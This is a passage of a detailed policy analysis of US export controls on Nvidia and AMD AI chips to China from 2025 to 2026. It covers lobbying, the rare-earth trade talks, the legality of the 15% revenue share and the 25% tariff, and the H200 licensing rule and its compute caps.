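Huang spent the next three months building support. Nvidia had hired Robert O'Brien, a national security adviser in Trump's first term, who conveyed urgency about DeepSeek and Huawei. Kevin McCarthy, a former Republican speaker of the House, carried the same message. Huang spent about two hours with members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee in early May and traveled with Trump to the Middle East later that month. Sacks shared Huang's fear of losing the market to Chinese rivals, and together they won over Lutnick, whose department grants the licenses. On July 10 the three met with Trump at the White House. Four days later Nvidia announced that the H20 was coming back.

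The relationship also involves money. Nvidia committed $25 million to Trump's White House ballroom, and Trump has acquired millions of dollars of Nvidia shares since returning to office. A White House spokesperson said that independent managers handle his portfolio. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, has called the relationship "a potential corruption issue". No published account shows that the donation or the shares affected the July decision.

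### Rare earths and the trade talks

Manufacturers need rare earth metals to make strong magnets for cars, phones and weapons, and China produces around 90% of the world's supply. In April 2025, as the United States raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 145% and China raised tariffs on American goods to 125%, China suspended exports of seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Gordon (2025) wrote in *U.S.-China chip war* that the suspension froze industries in both the United States and Europe. American car makers and defense contractors had no quick substitute. According to Caixin Global (2025), the United States aims to have a major magnet supply of its own by 2028, so China will keep much of this leverage for several years.

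Washington responded by blocking sales to China of chip-design software, airplane parts and some chemicals by late May. After talks in Geneva in May and London in June, the two governments began lifting their restrictions. In late June, Lutnick told Bloomberg that China would deliver rare earths and then "we'll take down our countermeasures" (Dlouhy, Leinz and Mathieu, 2025). On July 2 the Commerce Department lifted the software restriction, about five weeks after imposing it.

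Officials gave conflicting accounts of whether the H20 was part of this exchange. In June Bessent told senators, "There is no quid pro quo in terms of chips for rare earths" (Export Compliance Daily (2025)). When a senator asked whether China would get better access to advanced chips, he cited the H20 restriction as proof that the administration was doing the opposite. On July 15 he called the same restriction "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London". That day, Lutnick said that "in the magnets deal" the United States had told China it would resume selling the chips. Asked again about a quid pro quo, Bessent said it was "all part of a mosaic". Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China* (2025) reports both the June and July statements.

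If Lutnick was right about what negotiators had told China, either Bessent didn't know about it in June or his answer to the Senate was misleading. Or negotiators may have made no firm promise, and officials may have made the decision for other reasons and then presented it as a concession to Beijing.

Past administrations had mostly kept national security controls out of trade talks with China. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, wrote that China had tried for more than 40 years to make the controls negotiable and that "they have finally succeeded". He also asked why allies should restrict their own sales of chipmaking equipment if the United States was prepared to trade its controls away. None of the reasons the three officials gave in July dealt with the supercomputer risk, the official ground for the April restriction.

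### A control traded away in writing

The H20 bargain, if there was one, has to be pieced together from interviews. The record is much clearer for a later control, the Affiliates Rule, which BIS issued on September 29, 2025. It extended the restrictions of the Entity List, a blacklist of foreign companies and institutions that generally can't receive controlled American goods without a license. Until then the restrictions covered only the names on the list, so a listed company could buy through a subsidiary with a different name. The new rule also covered any foreign company in which listed parties together held 50% or more. For example, it would cover a joint venture if two listed companies held 30% and 20% of it. The rule also covered companies owned by parties on a separate list of military buyers and by some targets of US sanctions.

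The Affiliates Rule was in force for six weeks. On October 30, the United States and China agreed to a one-year truce in Busan, South Korea. Washington agreed to suspend the rule and Beijing agreed to suspend its restrictions on rare earth exports, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months*. BIS put the American suspension into effect in November, without saying that the loophole had closed or that the rule had been a mistake.

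The suspension's dates have since matched the truce's. In September 2026 Bessent announced that the two countries had extended the truce by two months, and on November 5 BIS extended the suspension to match. As of early December 2026, both run through January 10, 2027, after which the rule will come back into force unless BIS acts again. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) reports that BIS gave no substantive reason for the extension and has not said whether it will change the rule. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* advises companies to prepare, but warns that the timing may depend as much on trade diplomacy as on compliance policy.

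A suspension with an end date is a more useful bargaining tool than a repeal, because the government can threaten to let the suspension lapse. But the control has no effect while it is suspended. A listed Chinese company can keep buying through its unlisted subsidiaries, and has had more than a year's warning to rearrange its ownership.

### Who objected

The decision divided Republicans and drew criticism from Democrats. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House China committee, had "strongly supported" the April restriction and demanded an explanation from the Commerce Department. The committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, called the reversal "dangerously inconsistent" with the administration's earlier position. Democrats on the Senate Intelligence Committee wrote to Lutnick about an "abrupt and inexplicable decision".

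Two former Biden officials were blunter, though their criticism is less surprising than Moolenaar's. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, who had advised the Commerce Department, said after reports of the 15% payment that the Trump administration seemed to be "trading away national security protections for revenue". Aaron Bartnick, a former White House technology official, later blamed the habit of "personalizing policy decisions".

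Dissent inside the administration is harder to document because the accounts of it come from unnamed sources. Those sources agree that security-minded officials wanted the H20 restricted in April, and that Trump later often overruled such officials. Miller told Gordon in August that pushback from Congress, the press and the bureaucracy would probably discourage further loosening, but Trump still allowed the H200 in December.

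### Which cause weighed most

Trade talks can explain the reversal even without Nvidia's influence. Three senior officials said on the same day that the H20 was part of the negotiations, and the government had just lifted its software controls in the same talks. Ray Wang, a semiconductor researcher at the Futurum Group, saw the H20 licenses as part of the truce and the 15% payment as a later addition.

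Several facts fit that account badly. Officials had spent months preparing the April restriction for security reasons, not as something to trade. If Beijing had bargained hard for the H20, it is odd that its regulators summoned Nvidia over possible back doors within weeks of getting it. Trump's description of his August meeting with Huang also sounds like a favor to a company: "If I'm going to do that, I want you to pay us something." If he had already promised the chips to China, he would have had less leverage to demand payment from Nvidia.

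But Huang's access was not enough by itself, since he had it in April and lost. Rediff's *Jenson Huang Lobbied Trump To Lift Export Ban On Chips To China* cites reports that he lobbied Trump again in October 2025 to allow more advanced chips, before a meeting with China's president, Xi Jinping, and that Trump decided against it. Huang won in July, when Lutnick and Sacks were on his side and the administration wanted to settle a trade dispute. Most likely, the trade talks made it easy to offer a concession, and Huang's lobbying largely determined that it would include the H20. The policy arguments probably mattered most because they gave Sacks and Lutnick a case to make in public and to a president who already liked Huang.

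This could change if more of the record comes out. The public does not know what American negotiators told China about the H20 in Geneva or London, whether anyone in government reassessed the supercomputer risk before July, or what security officials advised. The Senate Banking Committee began asking questions in December 2026, after reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips, may have helped smuggle the chips to China. The committee is also asking about Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence. Only the timing links that relationship to the H20, and Trump has said the government has no evidence that Huang did anything unlawful.

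At the December 3 hearing, Warren said that one of the main questions was "why our government let him do that" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Lutnick is the official best placed to answer. The committee has asked him to appear on December 17 and has authorized a subpoena in case he doesn't (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

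## Was the 15% revenue share legal, and what became of it?

On August 10, 2025, two days after the first H20 licenses were issued, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia would give the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales to China in exchange for the licenses, and that AMD would pay the same share on its MI308. Reason's *U.S. Revenue Grab on Chip Exports Raises Legal, Economic Alarms* (2025) cites the newspaper's report that no American company had ever agreed to share revenue for export licenses.

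Trump confirmed the deal at a press conference the next day. Associated Press' *‘We negotiated a little deal’* (2025) reported that he had asked for 20% and that Huang had talked him down to 15%. Trump defended the sale by calling the H20 "obsolete". Nvidia said only that it follows the rules the government sets.

### An export tax, or a fee for a license?

The Constitution's Export Clause forbids any "Tax or Duty" on goods "exported from any State", and the Supreme Court has enforced it strictly. In 1998 the Court struck down a charge on cargo leaving US ports because it had "the indicia of a tax", even though Congress had approved it as a "user fee", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration pay-to-play tactics on AI chip sales to China?* That charge was 0.125% of the cargo's value. Nvidia's 15% rate was 120 times as high, and Congress had not approved it.

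A charge on exports can survive a legal challenge if it pays for a government service and roughly matches the exporter's use of that service. A percentage of sales doesn't match that use, because BIS does about the same work on a license for $1 billion of chips as on one for $10 million. A 15% share would be $150 million on the first and $1.5 million on the second.

The government's best answer was that Nvidia's H20s are made in Taiwan and can go to China without passing through the United States, so they are arguably not "exported from any State". The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thought this weakened the constitutional case against the revenue share. Vivian Dong agreed in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* (2026), but added that the Supreme Court had never squarely ruled on the point. Dong works for Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology,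 a group that wants someone to sue.

Under the Export Control Reform Act, "no fee may be charged in connection with" the submission, processing or consideration of a license application, wherever the goods ship from. Former officials pointed to this language within days. Thea Kendler, a former Commerce Department official, told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that the authority for the payments was "murky, even if these are side deals outside the licensing process".

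The government could have replied that applying was free and that Nvidia would owe money only later, on chips it sold. But if officials would have refused the license without the promise of money, the promise was part of their consideration of the application. Trump had described the deal that way, saying he wanted Nvidia to pay if he was going to allow the sales.

That remark also weakens the defense that Nvidia paid voluntarily. Anyone may give money to the US Treasury, but donors don't usually negotiate the amount. The arrangement is also hard to defend as a contract, because a company's signature can't give BIS a power that Congress has withheld. Dong went further and argued that any charge meant to raise general revenue is a tax, whatever its name, and that only Congress can impose one. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, reported a former official's view that the deals smelled of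 "bribery or blackmail, or both", but suggested that they might technically pass legal scrutiny.

### What came of the 15%

The administration never put the arrangement into a public rule. Days after the announcement, the White House conceded that the legality and mechanics were "still being ironed out", according to Tom's Hardware's *White House confirms it's still figuring out the legality*. On August 27, when Nvidia had yet to ship any H20s under the licenses, its finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that officials had expressed an "expectation" of 15% but had not published a regulation requiring it. Her wording suggests that Nvidia probably had no signed contract. Gordon (2025), in *Nvidia still isn’t sure if it can sell chips to China*, quoted a warning in Nvidia's filing that any request for a share of revenue "may subject us to litigation" and help competitors that didn't have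 to pay.

Nvidia's H20 sales came to about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October 2025, according to VectorShift, a website that summarizes earnings calls. Even if all those chips went to China under a license, the government's 15% share would have been only $7.5 million. Neither side appears to have announced a payment.

Derek Scissors, a China specialist at the conservative American Enterprise Institute, told the Associated Press in August that he didn't think the arrangement was "at all durable", because it was plainly a tax. The 15% share didn't last, as he predicted, but a charge for access to China came back four months later at a higher rate.

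### How an export payment became an import duty

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the revenue. Huang told members of Congress a year later that Trump had opened at 50%, that he himself had offered 15%, and that they had settled on 25% (Cameron, 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*).

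Nvidia's own lawyers seem to have doubted that the company could legally pay the government the 15% share. In early December 2026 Tim Teter, its general counsel, spoke to lawmakers behind closed doors. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, then said Teter had warned the company that there was no legal or constitutional way to hand over profits, and that the administration devised a tariff to get around this. The New Republic published the statement in *Nvidia’s Top Lawyer Confirms Trump Put Our National Security for Sale*. Meeks opposes the policy and was summarizing a private interview, but his account fits the design of the rules that followed.

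Suppose Alibaba orders $100 million of H200s, which are made in Taiwan. If Nvidia applies to ship them straight to China, BIS will presumably refuse. The January 2026 rule on the H200 offers case-by-case review only for exports from the United States and keeps the presumption of denial for chips shipped from anywhere else, as the law firm Covington (2026) pointed out. Nvidia must also have an independent laboratory in the United States test the chips, or a representative sample, before export. The chips therefore have to go to the United States first.

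Chips that arrive in the US for laboratory testing before going to China owe a 25% import duty, which Trump imposed by proclamation the day after BIS released its rule. The duty on $100 million of chips is $25 million. Importers can normally reclaim a duty when they re-export the goods, a refund called drawback, but EY's *US Section 232 proclamation imposes 25% tariff on certain semiconductors* (2026) notes that the proclamation does not allow drawback. The Treasury therefore keeps the money after the chips leave for China.

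The proclamation exempts the same chip from the tariff if it stays in the United States for data centers, research, startups, repairs, consumer and industrial products or government use, or for any other use the Commerce Secretary decides will strengthen the domestic supply chain.

| | 15% on the H20 | 25% on the H200 |
|---|---|---|
| What the rate applies to | revenue from licensed sales | value of the chips on entering the United States |
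| Published authority | none | presidential proclamation under Section 232 |
| Route | can go directly from Taiwan to China | Taiwan to the United States to China |
| Export Clause problem | weaker | stronger |
| License fee problem | direct | depends on how courts read "in connection with" |

### Is the tariff legal?

Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president "adjust the imports" of a product if the Commerce Secretary finds that they threaten national security. It was a stronger legal basis than some others Trump had used. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorize the president to impose tariffs, and contrasted it with Section 232, which does.

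This tariff, however, hardly adjusts imports. The Commerce Secretary found that the United States depends too heavily on foreign chips, yet the duty exempts nearly all the foreign chips that Americans use and falls on chips that pass through the country only because BIS requires it. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), an analysis by Congress's nonpartisan research staff, suggested that a court might see the policy as "adjusting imports to impose tariffs". In the tariff's favor, it noted that the duty might apply to some chips meant for domestic use, that a company could avoid it by manufacturing in the United States, and that judges have traditionally deferred to presidents on tariffs.

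Moving the payment to customs helps the government argue that it isn't breaking the ban on license fees. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, suggested that this might be the point of the tariff. BIS itself charges nothing, and its rule doesn't mention the 25%. But the ban's words "in connection with" are broad enough to cover a charge under one law that a company must pay to use a license under another, and no court has interpreted them. The Ukrainian outlet Focus.ua's *Трамп вимагав половину доходу Nvidia від продажу H200 Китаю* reported that Huang told lawmakers the payment was a license fee and not a share of revenue. That makes the government's position a little harder to defend, because the act forbids license fees.

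The government loses its best constitutional argument with the detour, because an H200 bound for Alibaba now leaves from American soil. The Supreme Court has applied the Export Clause not only to taxes on exported goods but also to taxes on shipping documents and on insurance for export voyages, because these were so closely tied to exporting. A duty on chips that enter the country only to be tested and sent out again seems at least as closely tied. The government's reply is that the duty falls on arrival and that not every chip subject to it has to be an export. Dong considers this the weaker argument, and it probably is, but a court inclined to take the tariff at face value could rely on it.

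### Who would sue?

Nobody appears to have asked a court to strike down either charge. In January 2026 two Nvidia shareholders sued the company in Delaware, citing the ban on license fees, but they asked only to see company records.

The chip companies are the obvious plaintiffs, but they have little to gain from suing, because if a court struck down the 25%, the administration could refuse the licenses. Cameron reports that Huang told lawmakers the chance to take part in the Chinese market was "a big gift". When the tariff came out, Nvidia said it "strikes a thoughtful balance that is great for America", according to Jacobs in *The US formalizes 25% tariff on Nvidia H200 and AMD MI325X chips*.

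Export control decisions are also exempt from the usual court challenges to federal agencies. Dong argued that judges can still intervene when an agency violates a specific and mandatory prohibition, and that "no fee may be charged" is about as specific as a statute gets. In two earlier cases against BIS, the plaintiffs could not cite such a prohibition.

She also listed many other possible plaintiffs, including Huawei, which now faces more competition in China; cloud companies that rent computing power to Chinese customers and could lose business to chips sold there; American AI developers, which face better-equipped rivals; and buyers elsewhere, who may wait longer for their orders. But a plaintiff in federal court has to show that a ruling in its favor would repair the harm. These harms all come from the licenses, and a judge might strike down the payment and leave the licenses in place.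 Dong answered that, by Trump's own account, there would have been no licenses without the payment. That is a reasonable inference, but a judge would have to accept it before deciding whether the charge is legal.

States have a neater argument, because the payment itself hurts them. A state typically taxes a company on its net income, multiplied by the share of its sales made in that state. If a tenth of Nvidia's sales were in a state with a 9% rate, a $600 million charge would cost that state:

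$600 million × 10% × 9% = $5.4 million

But Nvidia would have earned nothing from these sales without licenses, so the state is worse off only compared with the government granting the licenses for free. It is also unclear why a governor would pick this fight for $5 million.

### How much money has the government collected?

There seems to be no official total. The amount for the first half of 2026 can't have been large, because Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee on July 14 that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

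Sales then picked up briefly. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reported that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter ending October 25, 2026, and that it had stopped shipping them by November 17. Nvidia did not say how much of that total came from the H200, but if all of it did and Nvidia declared the chips at their full sale price, the duty was $600 million.

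The real figure could be higher, because the duty is due when the chips enter the United States, before China decides whether to let them in. About 600,000 H200s were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong for that decision. If all of them had come through the United States and the duty had been paid in full, those chips alone would have brought in $3 billion, assuming a price of $20,000 each.

### Can a security risk have a price?

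Many critics cared less about the legal basis than about the logic of charging for a license. They argued that a 15% payment would not make selling the H20 to China safer if the sale endangered the United States, and that a harmless sale should not need a license. Representative Krishnamoorthi said that chip controls "aren't bargaining chips, and they're not casino chips either". The Progressive Policy Institute, a center-left think tank, argued that export decisions should rest on the best security analysis available and that mixing in revenue was a bad mistake.

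Defenders of the deal can reply that risk comes in degrees. Officials routinely approve slightly risky exports, and once they have judged a sale acceptable, the public may as well get something from it. Trump's remarks about an old chip amount to this argument. According to Gordon, Bessent went further and presented the deal as a model for other companies that want to sell sensitive technology to China.

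For that to work, officials have to settle the security question before anyone discusses money. They had called the H20 a supercomputer risk in April, and nobody has published an assessment that changed that finding. Both the 15% rate and the later 25% rate came out of haggling between Trump and Huang, and nobody has linked either to an estimate of harm. This weakens the defense that the charge rises with the danger of the chip, although the 25% rate did apply to a stronger chip, with 6.7 times the H20's TPP.

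Scissors compared trading security for tax revenue to cutting the defense budget. By that comparison the price was very low, since the United States spends roughly $1 trillion a year on defense and $600 million covers about five hours of that. A Treasury secretary is unlikely to approve a dangerous sale for sums like that. The bigger effect is probably that companies learn they can negotiate security restrictions with the president.

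The design of the H200 route also supports the critics. The laboratory test confirms that a chip is no more powerful than its license allows, but it can't show who uses the chip after it reaches China, where diversion to the military would happen. According to Meeks, Teter was not aware of Nvidia checking on any H200s after delivery. The Congressional Research Service cited reporting that it was "widely accepted" that the real purpose of testing in the United States was to let the government collect its 25%.

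The charge also weakens the administration's case for allowing the sales. Lutnick and Sacks wanted Chinese companies to buy American chips instead of Huawei's, and a 25% duty makes the American chips more expensive unless Nvidia absorbs it. Nvidia has warned that it may not be able to pass such costs on to customers. In 2025, the Tax Policy Center, a Washington research group, said the 15% share was in effect an export tax and might harm many of the president's priorities.

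Lawmakers asked Huang in December 2026 whether the same arrangement could extend to Blackwell chips. He said he wanted the rate to be as low as possible and that Nvidia would comply with whatever the government decided.

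## How did the H20 decision lead to the H200, and where did the loosening stop?

The H20's return was brief. Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying it, and Nvidia soon halted production, according to Domino Theory's *Why Nvidia’s B30A Could Destroy the U.S.’s AI Advantage*. In late August 2025, Huang told reporters in Taipei that he was already offering China "the follow-on to H20".

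Lutnick's argument for selling the H20 also supported selling something stronger. He had wanted American chips to stay one step ahead of what China could build, but on paper the H20 was already behind. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Institute for Progress, 2025) lists a TPP of about 12,000 for Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910C, five times the H20's 2,368. Huawei could not make many of them, but on specifications alone, Lutnick's reasoning implied that the H20 was too weak.

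### Half a Blackwell

On August 11, at the press conference where he confirmed the 15% payment, Trump ruled out selling China the full Blackwell, which he called "super-duper advanced". But he said he might allow a version with "30% to 50%" taken off, according to PC Gamer's *Trump says Nvidia's 'super-duper advanced' Blackwell AI chips*. He compared this to selling another country fighter jets 20% less capable than America's.

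News reports called the proposed chip the B30A. Nvidia's flagship Blackwell at the time, the B300, had two processors and eight stacks of memory. The B30A would reportedly have had one processor and four stacks, with half the performance at about half the price. An Nvidia spokesperson told The Wire China that the company had not planned any product called B30A. Reuters cited a report that several Chinese customers had already received samples (*US to block Nvidia’s sale of scaled-down AI chips to China*, Business Recorder, 2025).

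Trump's comparison with jets doesn't work for chips, because AI developers can connect thousands of chips to work together, while an air force can't combine two weak jets into a strong one. A customer offered a chip with half the performance at half the price can buy twice as many. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) estimated that a training cluster of B30As would cost only about 20% more than an equally powerful cluster of B300s.

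The institute also estimated what large sales would do to the balance of new computing power in 2026. It expected American companies to design chips worth 6.89 million B300s, with 75% going to the United States, and China to make the equivalent of 167,000:

6.89 million × 75% ÷ 167,000 ≈ 31

The United States would add 31 times as much compute as China if no American chips reached China. If smugglers brought 4% of the chips into China, the ratio would fall to about 11 or 12. If Chinese companies also bought B30As on the scale they had bought from Nvidia before the 2022 controls, it would fall to 4. The figure with smuggling is the better starting point because many chips were already being smuggled into China.

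Huang lobbied for Blackwell sales before Trump's October 30 summit with Xi, but senior administration officials opposed them. According to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Magzter, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told Trump that the sales would threaten national security by strengthening China's data centers. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and Lutnick, who had defended H20 sales in July, also opposed them. The United States was already preparing other concessions in exchange for rare-earth magnets.

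After the meeting, Trump said he and Xi had discussed chips but not Blackwell (Bloomberg Government's *Trump Says Nvidia Chip Talks With Xi Didn’t Cover Blackwell*, 2025). On November 2 he said the most advanced chips would stay with American companies. Two days later his spokeswoman, Karoline Leavitt, said Blackwell was "not something we're interested in selling to China at this time" (The Standard's *Nvidia cannot sell its most advanced AI chip to China*). That week the White House reportedly told federal agencies that it would not license the cut-down version of Blackwell either.

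### Why the H200 was acceptable a month later

On November 24 Lutnick told Bloomberg News that Trump was considering sales of the H200, according to S&P Global (2025). On December 8 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25%. The H200 was the same chip American companies had been using since 2024, not a version weakened for China.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Decision |
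|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4.0 | licensed from August 2025 |
| B30A, as reported | over 28,000 | 4.0 | refused in November 2025 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4.8 | allowed in December 2025 |

The H200 has 6.7 times the H20's TPP. The B30A would have had nearly twice the H200's TPP, but much of that gap comes from 4-bit arithmetic, which the B30A's Blackwell design supports and the H200's older Hopper design doesn't. The Institute for Progress puts Blackwell's 4-bit speed at three times its 8-bit speed, so a B30A would have done about 2,400 trillion 8-bit operations a second, compared with the H200's 1,979 trillion. In late 2025 no leading developer was known to train large models in 4-bit arithmetic, so for the training methods of the time the refused B30A would have been only about a fifth faster than the approved H200. Its memory would have been slower than the H200's, as Chris McGuire of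 the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a New York think tank, noted in *China's AI Chip Deficit*.

Price was a more important difference. The Institute for Progress estimated that an H200 cluster matching a B300 training cluster would cost about 50% more, and a B30A cluster 20% more. The extra cost is a handicap, but a government determined to catch up could subsidize it.

In public, Trump explained the decisions mostly by the chips' age. He had called the H20 "obsolete" and now described the H200 in similar terms, but American developers weren't treating the H200 as obsolete. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented AI clusters mainly used Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, and earlier generations had typically been used to train leading models for about four years.

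### What the January 2026 rule required

The rule implementing the announcement took effect on January 15, 2026. BIS would review an application to export a chip to China or Macau case by case if the chip had a TPP under 21,000 and a memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second, and if the exporter supplied several certifications. Without the certifications, BIS would still presume denial.

For each chip model, a new quantity cap limited an exporter's total sales to China and Macau at half of what it had shipped to American customers for use in the United States. The count started with the model's first American sale, so the allowance could only grow. The cap also closed a loophole. Nvidia had responded to each earlier limit by designing a chip that fit under it, but a chip designed only for China would have no American sales, so its allowance would be zero.

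Exporters also had to certify that the sales would not delay any American order for their advanced chips, or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. Read literally, this would have ruled out nearly all new production. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, noted in *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) that the head of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, had described the company's most advanced capacity as "about three times short" of demand.

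The Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) distinguished between chips in stock and new ones. Nvidia reportedly had 700,000 H200s in inventory at the end of 2025. Customers had bought only 23,000 Hopper chips in the last quarter of that year, down from 791,000 in one quarter of 2024, so there was little evidence that selling the stock to China would deprive American buyers. New H200s, however, use the same memory stacks as Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip. The institute estimated that making 100,000 H200s could delay about 75,000 B200s, so that American buyers would lose 1.7 times as much processing power as China gained.

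Nvidia had made roughly 250,000 new H200s for China by early March 2026, then reportedly moved that production capacity to its next generation of chips, Vera Rubin. BIS had not published any method for deciding whether such production took chips from Americans. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), another Washington think tank, argued in *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* that BIS could hardly check the exporters' claims without seeing the factories' order books.

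The conditions on customers were strict on paper. Military, intelligence and weapons users could not receive the chips or rent access to them. The Chinese buyer had to explain how it would screen its own customers and protect the chips, and the exporter had to list any cloud customers from China and seven other countries. Cloud providers and their customers needed BIS's permission to pass model weights trained on the chips to undisclosed users.

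Once the chips were in China, though, BIS depended on Chinese companies to keep these promises. IAPS noted that a buyer who could import hundreds of thousands of chips under one license would have little reason to fear losing the next license. CNAS added that Chinese law requires companies to help the military and security services, so it is unrealistic to expect Alibaba to report when they use its cloud.

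The licenses BIS granted suggest it did not apply the military condition very broadly. *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* (Eastland and Ford, Bloomberg, November 2026) reported that Tencent received permission to buy 150,000 chips, although the Pentagon had put it on its list of Chinese military companies in January 2025. BIS uses a different test for military buyers, so the license may have complied with the rule.

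BIS could enforce the laboratory test much more easily. The test covered memory capacity and link speed as well as the two limits. It would have caught an exporter who shipped a stronger chip under a false label, but nobody seriously doubted the H200's performance.

### What BIS still presumed it would refuse

A presumption of denial still applied to China for chips at or above either threshold, including Nvidia's flagship Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. It also still applied to eligible chips shipped to China from anywhere except the United States, and to all controlled AI chips for Russia, Iran and the other arms-embargoed countries.

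The presumption of denial also still applied to Chinese-owned companies outside China. Alibaba could apply to install H200s in Hangzhou but would probably be refused the same chips for a data center in Malaysia. CFR's *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* called this a "double-edged sword" because it protected American cloud companies from Chinese competition abroad but meant the approved chips would all be in China, where American officials had the least ability to see what happened to them.

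### A threshold built around two products

BIS named two chips in the rule, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The H200's TPP of 15,832 is well below the new limit of 21,000. The MI325X is much closer to the limits. Its commonly quoted peak speed gives a TPP of about 20,900, less than 1% under, and AMD's *A New Standard in AI Performance* lists its memory bandwidth as 6 terabytes a second, 8% under the limit of 6.5 terabytes. The cut-down Blackwell would have passed the memory test and failed on TPP. Officials seem to have set the limits to separate the chips they had decided to allow from those they had decided to refuse.

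The old threshold for China was 4,800, so the level at which BIS presumes denial rose 4.4-fold. CFR put the increase at 13 times, apparently because it started from 1,600, the TPP at which the 2023 density test began. The 4.4-fold figure is fairer for large chips like these, because a chip with the Hopper processor's area of 814 square millimeters would have crossed the old density limit at a TPP of 5.92 × 814, or 4,819, just above the 4,800 limit that already applied.

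Officials had used a product as a guide before, when they set the 2022 threshold just below the A100's TPP, but they meant that limit to stay fixed as the technology advanced. In practice, a limit based on a risk differs from one based on a product in what would lead officials to change it.

If officials had based the limit on how much computing power a developer needs to train a model that can help design weapons, they would revise it as they learned more about that danger. They would probably have to lower it over time, because better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a model of a given ability. Officials who base the limit on a product don't have that reason to lower it, and they raise it when Nvidia releases a better chip because the old one then looks less sensitive.

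BIS stated in the rule that the conditions were meant to ensure that China's advanced computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States", a goal that a narrow American lead would satisfy. CFR described the policy since 2022 as keeping "as large of a lead as possible" over China in AI, and argued that the H200 decision had effectively ended that policy.

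### Should the limit move with technology?

Kessler defended the change on the day BIS released the rule. "Export controls should evolve with changes in technology, while protecting national security," he said in BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). He also said controlled sales of the H200 would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, supported the sales in *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) for much the same commercial reasons Huang had given for selling the H20, but it opposed the 25% charge.

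Kessler is right that a threshold that never moves eventually catches ordinary goods, as the 2023 one had already caught a gaming card. Officials then end up spending their time on licenses for consumer electronics. That justifies raising a limit once a chip no longer matters, but the H200 was still being used for much of the world's most demanding AI work.

The objection is that a limit defined by distance from the frontier rises every year by design, no matter how dangerous the older chips still are. CFR acknowledged that BIS did not write an automatic increase into the rule, but was concerned that the argument for letting China buy older chips in some proportion to American sales would apply to every generation in turn. Nvidia now releases a new generation roughly every year instead of every two or three years, so a policy of selling the previous generation would loosen faster than it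 would have when the controls began.

If the threshold were loosened, the cap would loosen too, because its size depends on how well a chip has sold in the United States. CFR calculated that applying the 50% formula to Blackwell in 2027 could allow 2.5 million GB300s, equal to about 9.5 million H100s by TPP. It estimated that this would increase the compute China installs that year by more than 1,000%, compared with relying on Chinese chips alone. IAPS noted in early 2026 that no law stopped the administration from extending the policy this way.

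If the permitted volume stays fixed, the effect is the reverse. CNAS pointed out that American compute had been growing about threefold a year, so a one-time sale of H200s would matter less each year. Chinese companies would get a large boost, and then the gap would start widening again. The harm depends heavily on whether the H200 was a single exception or the first of several.

### How much compute the cap allowed

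Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that the number of chips mattered most, and that selling a few hundred thousand would be a very different policy from selling several million. It cited an estimate that, without restrictions, China would buy more than 2 million in a year. In McGuire's scenario, 3 million H200s in 2026 would have given China more computing power that year than it could otherwise make until 2028 or 2029.

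The January cap was lower. CNAS estimated that Nvidia had sold about 2 million H200s, and assumed that 85% had gone to American customers:

2,000,000 × 85% × 50% = 850,000

Adding AMD's MI325X brought the total to about 890,000 H200s' worth of compute. CNAS assumed the government would approve only the two chips covered by its 25% tariff. If it also approved H100s and the other chips under the threshold, the total could reach 2.3 million. The Institute for Progress estimated 787,000 to 1 million for the H200.

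Analysts agreed less about how much this would add, because they disagreed about China's own production. CNAS averaged two forecasts to estimate that China would produce 390,000 H200 equivalents in 2026, so the permitted chips would have been 2.3 times domestic output. IAPS cited a range of about 227,000 to 606,000 a year, which puts the ratio between 1.5 and 4. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a later IAPS brief, said that China's total processing power would rise by over 250% against its projected 2026 baseline.

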